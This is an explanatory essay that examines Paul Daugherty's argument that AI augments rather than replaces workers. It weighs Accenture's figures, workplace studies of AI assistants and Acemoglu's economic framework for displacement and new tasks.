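# Paul Daugherty's argument that AI augments rather than replaces workers

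## What does Daugherty argue, and how did generative AI change it?

Paul Daugherty, a technology executive and author, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will mainly extend what workers can do and create new kinds of jobs, and will replace workers to a lesser extent. He spent 38 years at Accenture, a large consulting and technology services company, and was its chief technology and innovation officer for more than a decade. He retired in 2024, and Stanford HAI's profile *Paul Daugherty* lists him as AI advisory chair of TPG, a private equity firm. H. James Wilson, who leads technology research at Accenture, co-wrote most of the work. Nearly all of Daugherty's figures come from Accenture's research, and the company makes some of its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it is worth checking how it arrived at them.

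The debate is about two ways of using machines, automation and augmentation. Automation means that a machine does a task a worker used to do. Augmentation means that AI increases what a worker can do while the worker remains involved in the task. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks or hours that AI could affect in either way, so a high figure does not by itself predict layoffs. Generative AI produces text, code, images or other content, and the models behind ChatGPT are the best-known example. Generative models that work with text are called large language models.

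### The argument of *Human + Machine*

Daugherty, Wilson and their colleague Nicola Morini Bianzino set out a first version of the argument in *The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, a 2017 article for MIT Sloan Management Review. Accenture had studied more than 1,000 large companies that were already using or testing AI, and the three reported categories of new work at those companies. Daugherty and Wilson made the full argument in *Human + Machine* (2018), a book for managers that draws on research with 1,500 organisations.

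Daugherty and Wilson start from the business process, the series of steps a company follows to build a car or settle an insurance claim, and divide its history into three waves. In the first, Henry Ford broke car-making into steps that managers could measure and standardise. In the second, which began in the 1970s and peaked in the 1990s, companies used desktop computers and databases to automate back-office work. In the third, which AI makes possible, the process adapts while it runs. *Start Imagining a Future of Human + Machine*, the manifesto they published a month after the book, uses the phone map as a model. Live data keep changing the map, so each driver gets a route that suits the roads at that moment.

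Daugherty and Wilson acknowledge in the first chapter of *Human + Machine* that machines replaced many people during the second wave. The United States had lost five million manufacturing jobs since 2000, about half of them through efficiency gains and automation. Their optimism therefore depends on the third wave being different in kind. They argue that it is, because second-wave companies automated their existing processes, while third-wave companies rebuild processes from scratch around people and machines working together. But this difference depends on what managers do with the technology, and a company can still use machine learning to automate its existing processes. Daugherty and Wilson concluded from a survey of 1,090 companies and 450 case studies that fewer than 10% had reached the third wave.

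They call the work that people and machines do together the "missing middle". It lies between work that only people do and work that only machines do, and they call it missing because "almost no one talks about it" and few companies try to fill it. In insurance claims, one of their examples, AI collects the data, makes a first analysis and handles the routine cases, while the claims processor takes the ambiguous files, the difficult judgements and the dissatisfied customers.

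On one side of the missing middle, machines help people. The authors distinguish three forms of this help, which they describe in *What Are The New Jobs In A Human + Machine World?*, an article on Indiana State University's site:

- Amplification gives a worker insight from data, often in real time. A worker might wear augmented-reality glasses that lay instructions over whatever she is looking at.
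- Interaction means that people deal with a system by talking or writing to it. The Swedish bank SEB built a virtual assistant called Aida, which fits the description, and tried it on 15,000 employees before offering it to a million customers.
- Embodiment joins AI to sensors and motors, so that a robot can share a workspace with people. The book's introduction, *What's Our Role in the Age of AI?*, opens at a BMW plant in Dingolfing, Germany, where a worker prepares a gear casing and a lightweight robot arm then sets a twelve-pound gear inside it.

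People also help machines, and the authors expect this work to create the new jobs. *Trainers* teach AI systems how to perform. The 2017 article gives the example of an "empathy trainer" and cites Koko, a New York startup whose software was meant to help assistants such as Siri and Alexa respond sympathetically to people's troubles. *Explainers* mediate between the technical staff and everyone else. An algorithm forensics analyst, for instance, would hold an algorithm accountable for its results. *Sustainers* keep the systems working as intended. An AI safety engineer, for example, would try to foresee an AI system's unintended consequences and deal with those that occur.

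In a comment posted soon after the 2017 article appeared, a reader named Joseph Psotka objected that it didn't estimate how many of these jobs there would be. He guessed that the three categories might hold a million jobs in total, while driving, retail and services would lose tens of millions within 15 years. Although his figures were guesses, the gap he found was real, because a list of job types doesn't show how many people will hold them. Another reader asked whether AI would eventually become its own trainer and explainer, which is a harder question for the theory.

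### What is forecast and what is advice

The book makes two kinds of claim, which need different evidence. Wilson and Daugherty state the forecast most plainly in *Collaborative Intelligence*, a Harvard Business Review article from the same year. They write that the replacement of workers throughout the economy is not the "inevitable, or even most likely, outcome", and that AI's larger effect will be to complement people. They also predict that companies that use AI to extend their employees' abilities and redesign their processes will outperform those that only add AI to existing processes.

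The rest is advice that managers should stop looking at single steps as candidates for automation, find out what frustrates customers, design the new process with the people who will work in it, and test it on a small scale before expanding. One example is Audi of America, whose technical help line took about 8,000 calls a month from dealers' mechanics. About 6% of them required an expert to travel to the dealership, which could take two days. Audi worked with its technicians and mechanics to develop a remote-controlled robot that lets the expert look under the hood from his own office, and tried it at 18 dealerships first. This is augmentation in the strict sense, because the mechanic still takes part in the work and learns from the expert while doing it.

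The forecast that AI will mainly augment workers depends on companies following the authors' advice. If fewer than one company in ten works in the recommended way, many more will have to adopt it for the forecast to hold. The authors expect this to happen because they think companies that only automate will lose to their competitors. They support this mostly with successful cases, which can show that the approach is possible but not how common it will become.

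### What he conceded from the start

Daugherty has never denied that AI would displace some workers. The 2017 article opens with the statement that "another wave of job displacement will almost certainly occur", before turning to the new jobs that its authors believed people were overlooking. In the book, he and Wilson mention that self-driving vehicles might one day replace taxi, delivery and truck drivers, and concede that this "may be true for certain jobs". Accenture's press release, *"Human + Machine," Management Playbook for Success in Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), is firmer, replacing "may" with "will" for some jobs. Harvard Business Review Press's description of *Human + Machine* (2018) warns that AI "will cause disruption" and that many people will need training for the new jobs. Daugherty and Wilson pledged their royalties to such training. A year later, in MIT Sloan Management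 Review's *Revisiting the Jobs Artificial Intelligence Will Create*, they added that employers should bear more of the burden of providing it.

Daugherty put the argument more simply in a talk at Northwestern University in October 2018, where he listed "Machines will take our jobs" among three myths about AI, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Accenture's Paul Daugherty Discusses Business Potential of Artificial Intelligence*. The book makes the weaker and more defensible claim that machines will take some jobs, but that this will matter less than what they add to the remaining jobs.

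### After ChatGPT: 40% of working hours

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Daugherty kept his thesis but applied it to much more work. Within about a year, he was also talking more openly about companies needing fewer people for the same work and about workers who do not use AI.

Daugherty first expanded his argument in May 2023, in the Fortune article *A.I. will potentially impact 40% of your working hours, according to Accenture*. He called generative AI "a multiplier of human capability" and stressed that the estimate was not a forecast of 40% of jobs disappearing. Within a given job, he expected AI to take over some tasks, assist with others and leave the rest alone. He also expected new tasks to appear, such as checking that people use the systems accurately and responsibly. He left open whether the changes would displace part of the workforce, listing this among the "big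 questions".

The figure comes from Accenture's report of the same year, *A New Era of Generative AI for Everyone*. Accenture's researchers took 332 work tasks from US labour statistics and picked out by hand the 200 that involve language. They linked the tasks to industries using the occupations that involve them and the number of people in each occupation. Language tasks accounted for 62% of working time. The researchers judged that language models could transform 65% of that time, or about 40% of all working time (0.62 × 0.65).

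The number estimates how much work the technology could affect, based on people's judgements of task descriptions, not how much it had already affected. It is also an average over very different jobs. Accenture's post for job seekers, *How generative AI will transform your work*, gives a range of 9% to 63% of the working day across 22 job categories. A later, much more detailed study by Accenture and the World Economic Forum covered more than 19,000 tasks in 867 occupations. According to Arnab Chakraborty's statement to the US Senate, the study sorted tasks into those with high potential for automation, those with high potential for augmentation, those with low potential for either, and those that don't involve language, which the models leave unaffected.

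AI can affect 40% of working hours without eliminating 40% of jobs. In a hypothetical office, ten people each work 40 hours a week, and 40% of each person's hours are exposed to AI. That makes 160 exposed hours out of 400, but no one's whole job is exposed. If AI halves the time the exposed tasks take, the office gains 80 hours a week, as much as two full-time workers supply. The company can use those hours to serve more customers or do work it never had time for, or it can employ eight people instead of ten. An estimate of exposure is not enough to predict which it will do, so Daugherty was right to reject the step from 40% of hours to 40% of jobs. For the same reason, the estimate doesn't support the view that few jobs will be lost.

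The split between the two kinds of exposure is more troublesome for Daugherty. Accenture classed a task as automation if a language model could transform it with less involvement from a worker, and as augmentation if it would require more. In life sciences, 25% of working time fell under automation and 8% under augmentation. In natural resources, the shares were 20% and 5%. Most of the exposed time in these industries was therefore in tasks that would require less worker involvement. As the claims processor example shows, a company can automate several of a worker's tasks and still leave her with a job, perhaps a better one. But "augmentation" then describes the job as a whole, even though much of the work within it is automated. Whether the job survives depends on how much work is left and how much of it customers want.

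### "Consolidation"

The job types from the 2017 scheme were still in use after generative AI arrived. *We often hear that AI will take our jobs* (World Economic Forum, September 2023) presented trainers, explainers and sustainers as the areas where language models were likely to create work fastest. This only weakly confirms the scheme, because the Forum was summarising a paper it had worked on with Accenture.

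Three months later, Daugherty said that "there will be some consolidation" of jobs, a remark that critics of the thesis might quote first. He was speaking in San Francisco at Fortune's Brainstorm AI conference, which Accenture sponsored, and Robison (2023) reported the interview in *Accenture CTO says 'there will be some consolidation' of jobs*. "Consolidation" is Daugherty's word, but the explanation that productivity gains mean companies will need fewer people for the same tasks is Robison's paraphrase. Daugherty may have put it more cautiously or with conditions that the article leaves out. Robison also quotes him directly on his "biggest worry", which was about the jobs of people who would not use generative AI.

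Even read narrowly, this adds to the earlier concessions. In 2018, Daugherty and Wilson conceded that some jobs, like driving, were at risk because a machine might one day do them alone. Consolidation can happen where augmentation succeeds, because workers who get more done with AI can do the same work with fewer colleagues. When Unilever used AI to screen job applicants, for example, the time recruiters spent reviewing applications fell by 75% while the number of applications doubled, so each application took an eighth of the time. In their 2018 manifesto, Daugherty and Wilson present this as a success of collaboration and do not report what the recruiters did with the time saved.

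The manifesto predicted winners and losers among companies, but by the end of 2023 Daugherty was worried that workers who did not use generative AI would lose out. That fits his advice at the same event to "invest more in the people than in the technology". But dividing workers by whether they use AI leaves out those who use it well and whose employers still need fewer people, which is the group consolidation would affect.

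### The 2024 edition and the new skills

Daugherty and Wilson kept their theory. Their 2024 edition of *Human + Machine* adds a chapter on generative AI, and in its conclusion, *Creating Your Future in the Human + Machine Era*, they call the technology a "dramatic escalation of the human-machine symbiosis" identified in the first edition. They repeat the 40% estimate, for US working hours, and expect generative AI to add more than $10 trillion in value by 2038.

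Wilson and Daugherty (2024) give more practical advice in *Embracing Gen AI at Work*, a Harvard Business Review cover story that came out of the book. They estimate that companies can augment, automate or reinvent "more than 40% of all U.S. work activity", with the largest effects in law, banking, insurance and capital markets. They argue that most people will need one or more of three "fusion skills". *Intelligent interrogation* means instructing a language model so that it reasons better, for example by telling it to work step by step. *Judgment integration* means knowing when to step in because the model's output is uncertain or the model lacks the business or ethical context. *Reciprocal apprenticing* means adding the company's data and knowledge to the instructions so that the model fits the task, while learning how to give it harder tasks.

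All three names come from the first edition, which had eight such skills, but some of the content is new. In 2018, reciprocal apprenticing meant that a customer service worker served as a role model for an AI system designed to be easy to train. By 2024, anyone who could type a detailed request could do a version of it, and the authors note that a capability once confined to data scientists had become crucial in nontechnical roles. This is in tension with the forecast of new jobs. If every office worker trains the AI a little each day, training has become a skill within existing jobs, and a company may need fewer dedicated trainers.

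### September 2025: "the 40% was low"

Daugherty's latest public statement on these questions appears to be a September 2025 interview in CXOTalk's *AI Reality Check*, a year after he left Accenture. When the host, Michael Krigsman, asked how the 40% estimate had held up, Daugherty answered, "The 40% was low", and said further research put the share of working hours above 50%. He did not explain whether the estimate rose because the models had improved, because the researchers had counted more kinds of task, or both. He first said that AI *can* affect these hours, corrected himself to *will*, and then said that 50% is "the potential" and "not happening today". He said about 15% of organisations had made significant progress in using AI at scale somewhere in the business, roughly another third were close behind, and half were still experimenting.

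Daugherty told CXOTalk that generative AI was "both a threat and an opportunity" for his own industry, consulting and technology services, and that the "degrees of leverage in pyramids" would change. The pyramid is a consulting firm's structure of many junior staff under a few partners. He did not say that the junior ranks would shrink, though it is hard to see what else would make the change a threat to the existing model.

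Daugherty doubted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI that can exceed people at anything they do, was near. "I think we're far, far, far from that", he said, though he granted that eminent people he respects disagree. He gave no date by which anyone could check this estimate. He expected further progress to require combining language models with other methods, such as symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. His thesis depends more than he acknowledged on AGI being far off. The collaboration he describes requires the person to do something better than the machine, which in the insurance example meant handling ambiguity, exercising judgement and dealing with upset customers. If AI did all of these better, the missing middle would have no human side, except where people prefer to deal with a person or the law requires one.

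When a listener asked whether any jobs were still untouchable, Daugherty named physical work out in the world, which he thought AI would take much longer to affect. Yet a few minutes earlier he had predicted a breakthrough in robotics, probably bigger than ChatGPT's arrival, within about two years and "certainly about five". The two answers are consistent only if companies adopt robots slowly after the breakthrough. He does seem to believe that adoption is slow, since he told Krigsman that even if language models stopped improving that day, businesses would still need five or ten years to put them to use.

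## Do people working with AI do better than automation?

Daugherty and Wilson expect companies to keep people in the work because they think doing so gets better results, though Wilson has given different figures for the advantage. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's online journal, he said that companies focused on collaboration got results two to more than six times better than companies focused on "machine or human alone". *Humans Are Underrated*, an article on Salesforce's website, puts the advantage over companies that only automate at more than three times, and often more than six. Warwick Business School reported a lecture in which he said three times. The figures may well come from the same research. The Wharton figure covers both companies that only automate and companies that use people alone, but only the comparison with automation supports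 the argument against replacing workers.

### How Accenture compared companies

The 2017 study covered large companies that were already using or testing AI, and Warwick Business School describes the 1,500 organisations behind the book as early adopters. Such a sample is useful for learning what keen users of AI do, but it leaves out companies that decided against AI and probably many that tried it and gave up.

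According to Salesforce, the collaborating companies did better in "speed, scalability, flexibility, and decision-making" within their processes. A company can time a process, but "three times as flexible" means little unless readers know how flexibility was scored. None of the three accounts explains this.

The researchers would probably also have struggled to sort companies cleanly into collaborators and automators. For *Reworking the Revolution*, an Accenture paper from the same period, Shook and Knickrehm surveyed more than 1,200 executives working with AI. Of these, 74% planned to use AI to automate tasks to a large or very large extent within three years, and 97% intended to use it to enhance what workers could do, so most were planning both. Accenture's *Advancing Missing Middle Skills for Human–AI Collaboration* (2018) describes a financial technology company that automated and collaborated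 in a single project. It gave its simple customer service cases to an AI agent, let some employees go, and offered the remaining majority a chance to learn to handle serious cases alongside the chatbot.

Wilson also argues that companies that use AI mainly to displace staff get short-term productivity gains that "eventually stall". He quotes Elon Musk's admission that Tesla had automated too much, but to show from more than one case that such gains generally stall, researchers would have to follow the same companies for years. Daugherty told Knowledge at Wharton that work on the book had begun only two years earlier, so the researchers had little time to observe a stall unless the companies supplied older records.

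Even with better measures, a survey like this could not show that collaboration caused the better results. Well-managed companies are more likely to redesign jobs carefully and also to grow, with or without AI. Causation could also run the other way, since a profitable company can afford to experiment and retrain people. If the same executives report both how their company uses AI and how well it is doing, the enthusiastic ones will tend to rate both highly. A company could get a much better answer by randomly assigning some of its sites to automate a process and others to redesign it around people and AI.

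Accenture's later surveys have the same weakness. For a 2024 report, Accenture surveyed 2,000 executives in 12 countries. The trade publication destinationCRM reports that the 16% of companies with fully modernised, "AI-led" processes had 2.5 times the revenue growth of their peers and 2.4 times the productivity. These multiples resemble the earlier ones, but the successful companies are now those with AI-led processes, which isn't obviously the same as collaboration between people and AI. In 2026 the leading group was the 18% of organisations that Accenture called "Talent Reinventors". Lewis Silkin's *Talent Reinventors* (2026), a law firm's summary of the research, describes them as integrating talent in a distinctive way "and delivering measurable value". If Accenture picked the group partly for delivering value, its good results are to be expected.

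Shook and Knickrehm estimate that companies could increase revenue by 38% and their workforce by 10% by 2022 if they invested in AI and human-AI collaboration at the same rate as top performers. Warwick Business School misreports this as a finding that companies committed to such collaboration will achieve both increases. The 10% is projected employment growth that no company had yet recorded.

### Augmentation without synergy

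"People with AI do better" can mean better than people without AI, or better than AI without people. The first can be true when the second is false. Suppose a person working alone gets 70 out of 100 cases right, an AI alone gets 85, and the person using the AI gets 80. The AI has augmented the person, who gets ten more cases right, but the pair still gets five fewer right than the AI alone. There is no synergy, because that would require the pair to do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

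A person working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. If the AI gets 85 of 100 answers right, and the person corrects five of its mistakes but changes ten right answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 85 + 5 − 10 = 80. To beat the AI, the person has to correct more answers than she spoils. This depends less on how good she is overall than on whether she can tell when the AI is wrong.

Accounts of Wilson's favourite factory example make different comparisons. He told Knowledge at Wharton that BMW's teams of people and robots were about 85% more productive than the old assembly line, where industrial robots worked on one side of the factory and people on the other. That compares two ways of combining people with machines, so it doesn't show whether the teams would outperform a fully automated line. Salesforce's article describes the same 85% as an advantage over "either humans or robots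 working alone", which would be synergy.

Accenture does have an example of people and AI together doing better than either alone. Shook and Knickrehm describe a breast cancer detection test in which pathologists scored 96%, an AI system 92%, and the two combined 99.5%. The combination presumably did better because the pathologists and the system tended to make different mistakes. However, this was a single test by one team, and the pathologists already scored higher than the system on their own.

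### What AI adds to a person's work

Much of the best workplace evidence concerns the weaker claim, on which Daugherty is largely right. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. They compared agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Access raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by 15% on average. Daugherty has cited the study for a 14% gain, the figure in the 2023 version, which also reported a 34% gain for novices.

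Results varied widely around the average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better, while the best and most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found signs that the assistant helped agents learn and improved their English. This is augmentation in the sense Daugherty means, and it happened in a real workplace. But the study included no customers served by the AI alone, so it can't show whether agents using the assistant did better than the assistant would have done by itself. The average gain would also let an agent do the same work in about 13% less time, which could allow the "consolidation" Daugherty spoke of in 2023.

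A field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, found a similar pattern. According to *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed the AI's suggestions 39% of the time and the highest-performing fifth 18%. Average customer ratings rose from 2.18 to 2.98 for the bottom group and fell from 4.01 to 3.85 for the top group. If the researchers ranked agents by their earlier ratings, some of this convergence would have happened anyway, since unusually good and bad spells tend not to last. Still, two studies in different companies suggest that AI assistants help the least knowledgeable workers most, and that experts benefit less and sometimes do worse.

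In office work, the gains from using AI can be large enough to change how many people a task needs. Fortune (2025) describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, worked on product ideas alone or in teams, with or without AI. People working alone with AI did about as well as teams without it. This result is in tension with one of Wilson's examples of what machines cannot do. He told Salesforce that a machine would not be at all effective at devising a creative product concept for a new market, because it would have little data to learn from.

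How people use the AI matters as well. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, gave 244 consultants GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and a business problem that ended in a recommendation to a chief executive. They then sorted the consultants by how they had worked:

- "Cyborgs", 60% of the group, kept up a dialogue with the model through the whole task.
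- "Centaurs", 14%, used it for selected parts and kept control of the analysis.
- "Self-automators", 27%, handed over the entire job and accepted the output with few or no changes.

The centaurs were the most accurate. The cyborgs wrote equally persuasive memos, but when they asked the model to check its work, its replies sometimes led them to accept a wrong answer. The self-automators mostly passed on what the AI produced, so their results come close to a test of the AI alone. They were less accurate than the centaurs and wrote less persuasive memos. This is the most encouraging result for Daugherty and Wilson among these experiments, and it fits their advice about knowing when to step in. But the consultants chose their own style, which weakens the evidence. Those who kept control may have been better at the problem already, and might have beaten the others without AI.

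### When the pair beats the AI

The broadest evidence on whether people and AI together outperform either alone comes from a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

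The variation in results is more useful to a manager than the average. When people were better than the AI at a task, the pair usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. The people judging reviews were apparently not good enough at the task to know when to overrule the AI.

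The kind of task also mattered. Pairs tended to lose on decisions, such as diagnosing, classifying or forecasting, where someone picks from a set of options. They did better on creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, but only about one result in ten came from such a task, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. One plausible reason for the difference is that people and AI can divide up the work of creating something, whereas in a decision both are usually answering the same question.

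Daugherty and Wilson can fairly reply that almost none of the experiments divided the work in advance according to what people and AI each did best, which is what they recommend. Wilson told the business writer Bernard Marr about a global drinks company whose AI sales coach let salespeople spend less time at their computers and more with customers, including new ones. The company is extending it to another 1,500 salespeople. The AI and the salesperson aren't making the same judgement, so the result for fake reviews has little bearing on this case. The review of the experiments is therefore stronger evidence against putting a person in charge of every answer an AI gives than against redesigning the whole process.

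### As AI does more alone

The review's experiments mostly used systems far weaker than those of late 2026. Adding a person tended to hurt in tasks where the AI alone did better than the person alone, and the pattern suggests there will be more such tasks as AI improves. The same problem appears in the earlier example if the AI gets 95 cases right instead of 85. The person then has only five errors to correct, so if she still overrules ten correct answers, the pair will do worse than the AI alone, even if she catches every error.

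The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) measures how much paid work AI can do alone. AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, attempt real freelance projects. Their score is the share of projects in which judges rate the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

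When agents succeeded on only 2.5% of freelance projects of this kind, a company that wanted good work had to involve a person. An agent that scores 41.3% still falls short on most projects, so a person has plenty to fix, but their role has changed. If a client sent 100 similar projects to that agent, about 41 would come back good enough, and someone would have to find out which ones. That can be valuable work, though it may take far fewer hours than doing the projects. The index does not test people and agents together, so it doesn't show how much better a professional with Claude would do than Claude alone. But if an agent can finish about four in ten such projects alone, the case for collaboration can't rest only on the AI being unable to do the job.

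People may remain necessary for reasons other than performance. A client may want someone to take responsibility, or may not know what to ask for until a professional has talked it through. These reasons could preserve a good deal of work, but they are separate from the claim that a person working with AI performs better than AI alone. A company that keeps a person involved for these reasons may be paying for trust or accountability.

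### What became of the new jobs

Daugherty and Wilson also predicted that AI would create work as well as change it. The 2017 article, which the blog Notistecnicas (2017) reposted in full, forecasts that the new jobs will be "required at scale across industries". Gwynn (2017), in *Accenture innovation chief*, reported on a conference panel that November under a headline promising "a massive wave of new jobs". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates?*, the philosopher Samir Chopra remarked on the article's "optimistic note" and answered his title's question with "Maybe". The 2017 article gave no numbers that could settle the question.

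Trainers have the clearest record of the three types. In 2018 Daugherty and Wilson pictured their work as creative and fairly attractive. Wilson told his Warwick audience that many trainers came from the humanities or drama, and Daugherty told Knowledge at Wharton that Accenture was hiring "personality trainers" for its AI. Shook and Knickrehm mention that Microsoft had a poet, a novelist and a playwright working on the personality of Cortana, its digital assistant.

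Much of the human work of training AI has been data labelling, in which people tag or rate examples for a system to learn from. Billy Perrigo (2023) reported in Time that workers in Kenya, employed by the outsourcing company Sama, had labelled text for OpenAI for take-home pay of about $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and other violence so that a filter could learn to recognise such material. One contract can't represent all data labelling, but these workers fit the forecast's definition of trainers, since they taught an AI system how to perform. The forecast was right that this work would exist, but it left out that companies could send the work wherever labour was cheap and that some of it would be distressing.

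There is less evidence about explainers. Gopi Gopalakrishnan, a reader of MIT Sloan Management Review, asked how an explainer could do the job if even a system's developers no longer understood why it reached a decision. The 2017 article had a partial answer in LIME, a technique that tests a system without examining its inner workings. An analyst takes one decision, such as the choice of a candidate for a research job, makes small changes to the inputs and sees how the result changes. If changing the candidate's education alters the result and changing other details does not, education probably drove the choice. This can identify which facts mattered, but not how the system combined them. Software can largely run this procedure by itself, so a growing need for explanations may not produce many jobs for explainers.

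Sustainers are easier to find under other names. Accenture's job advertisement *Responsible AI Specialist* is for a role on a team that helps organisations build and use AI in line with laws and ethical norms, which is close to the "ethics compliance manager" of the 2017 article. There was a need for this work in 2017 too, since fewer than a third of the companies in Accenture's survey had high confidence that their AI systems were fair and open to audit. But an advertisement from the firm that predicted the job is weak evidence of demand across industries, and companies can also meet the need by adding these duties to the work of their existing lawyers, auditors and engineers.

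## Will firms use AI to complement workers or to replace them?

Even if people working with AI get better results, companies may keep fewer of them. A company might automate because it is cheaper, even if the results are slightly worse, or it might augment its staff and then employ fewer people. *Human + Machine* lacks a way to work out when a technology raises demand for workers and when it lowers it. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has spent years on this problem and has developed one, though his work isn't a reply to Daugherty.

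### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks that companies give either to people or to machines. New technology can then change the demand for labour in three ways:

- The displacement effect lowers demand, because machines take over tasks that workers did.
- The productivity effect raises it, because cheaper production lets companies sell more, and they need people for the tasks that machines haven't taken.
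- The reinstatement effect also raises it, because new tasks appear in which people have the advantage.

The accounting starts from an identity:

W × L = Y × s

W is the average wage and L the number of people employed, so W × L is the total wage bill, which serves as the measure of labour demand. Y is value added, meaning what an industry's output is worth beyond the materials and services it buys in. The share of Y that goes to workers is s. Automation lowers s, new tasks raise it, and both can raise Y. For small changes, this gives:

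% change in W × L ≈ productivity effect − displacement effect + reinstatement effect

So the wage bill grows only if extra output and new tasks together outweigh the tasks lost to machines. For a whole economy, Acemoglu and Restrepo add terms for shifts between industries and for changes in the relative cost of labour and machines. A fall in the wage bill can mean fewer jobs, lower pay or both.

Workers have more to fear from mediocre automation than from highly productive automation, if both take over the same tasks. Suppose automation cuts labour's share of an industry's value added by a tenth, from 60% to 54%. If the technology raises value added by 20%, the wage bill rises by 8% (1.20 × 0.90 = 1.08). If it raises value added by only 2%, the wage bill falls by about 8% (1.02 × 0.90 = 0.918). Acemoglu and Restrepo call the second kind "so-so automation". It is just good enough for a company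 to replace workers, but it saves too little to create much demand for them elsewhere. A self-checkout till, for example, replaces the cashier but saves little, because the customer still has to scan the shopping.

### A support centre with 100 agents

Augmentation leaves the tasks with the workers, so it might seem to avoid the problem. But it can also reduce the number of workers. Take a customer support centre with 100 agents, and suppose an AI assistant raises the number of enquiries each agent resolves by 25%. The number of agents the centre needs is:

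100 × (new volume ÷ old volume) ÷ 1.25

If enquiries stay at the same level, the centre needs 80 agents. If they grow by 10%, it needs 88, and it needs all 100 only if they grow by 25%. Every remaining agent uses AI and gets more done, as Daugherty hopes, but up to 20 jobs still disappear, which is the "consolidation" he mentioned in 2023.

The centre may not have to dismiss anyone. If 30 agents leave in a normal year, it can shrink to 80 agents by hiring 10 replacements instead of 30. The applicants it doesn't hire lose out, but a count of layoffs doesn't include them.

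Whether volume grows enough depends on how much more customers use the service when it gets cheaper or better. The assistant cuts the labour cost of each enquiry by a fifth, but that saving doesn't lead people to contact a help desk more often. The company could offer longer hours or more languages, which would use some of the spare time. In legal advice or software, lower prices might bring in many new customers.

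Lower costs can attract customers this way only if companies pass the savings on, and French companies don't expect to. Genre and Parpais report a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms about AI, conducted in early 2026. Over the next three years, the firms expected larger productivity gains, no significant fall in their selling prices and a moderately negative effect on employment. These expectations may prove wrong, but they are close to the support centre's first two cases.

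### Where Acemoglu and Daugherty agree

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, share much of Daugherty's optimism about what AI could do. They argue that a collaboration tool can be useful even if it makes mistakes, while an automation tool has to work almost flawlessly, and they expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation in most expert work. They also agree with him that AGI is distant, though that looks less certain now that AI agents' scores on freelance projects have jumped in the past year.

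One of the examples Acemoglu and colleagues give comes from Daugherty's old company. Accenture Federal Services helped the US patent office build More Like This, a tool that finds earlier patents similar to one an examiner has already picked out. If examiners use the time saved to make deeper comparisons that they couldn't make before, Acemoglu and colleagues would count the tool as good for workers. If it only lets them do the same searches faster, it may just save labour.

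They make this distinction because they define a "pro-worker" technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable, and helping someone work faster doesn't guarantee that. Their five categories, mostly with examples from electrical work, show how much the word "augmentation" can hide:

| Type of technology | Example | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their present tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Ambiguous |
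| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Ambiguous |
| Automates tasks | A robot installs the cables | No |
| Creates new tasks | Fibre optics, which need new expertise to install | Yes |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A device that lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a lab | Ambiguous |

Daugherty would call several of these augmentation, but Acemoglu and colleagues regard only the creation of new tasks as clearly good for workers. The assistant in the customer support study mostly belongs in the last row, since it helped novices far more than experts. That is good for novices, but experienced agents' knowledge may no longer be scarce, which would weaken their case for higher pay.

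### Why a firm might replace workers anyway

The main disagreement is about what companies will choose. Daugherty expects them to find augmentation more profitable. Acemoglu and colleagues think companies underinvest in pro-worker AI, though they admit that this is their informal reading and that no authoritative estimates exist.

One of their reasons is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because the company depends on what they know. Suppose a company sells $100 million of a product and pays the people who make it $60 million, though they would earn only $45 million in other jobs. Machines could make $97 million worth for $50 million. Leaving other costs aside, profit would rise from $40 million to $47 million, even though the company would produce less and the machines would cost more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Shareholders would gain $7 million, but workers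 would lose $15 million. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target such well-paid tasks for automation. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar motive, since machines make them less dependent on its members.

Companies that develop AI build what their customers ask for, so if customers mainly want to cut costs, these companies build tools for automation. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's ambition to create AGI, which directs money and talent towards machines that can work without people.

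Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who worked on the customer support study, made a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). A machine passes Alan Turing's test if people mistake it for a human, and Brynjolfsson thinks this gave researchers the wrong goal. The trap is that machines that imitate people can take their place, so workers lose bargaining power, and with it the political influence they would need to change course. He argues that augmentation would create more value in the long run, because it lets people do things that neither they nor machines could do before. However, he thinks engineers, managers and policymakers all have too much incentive to automate, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

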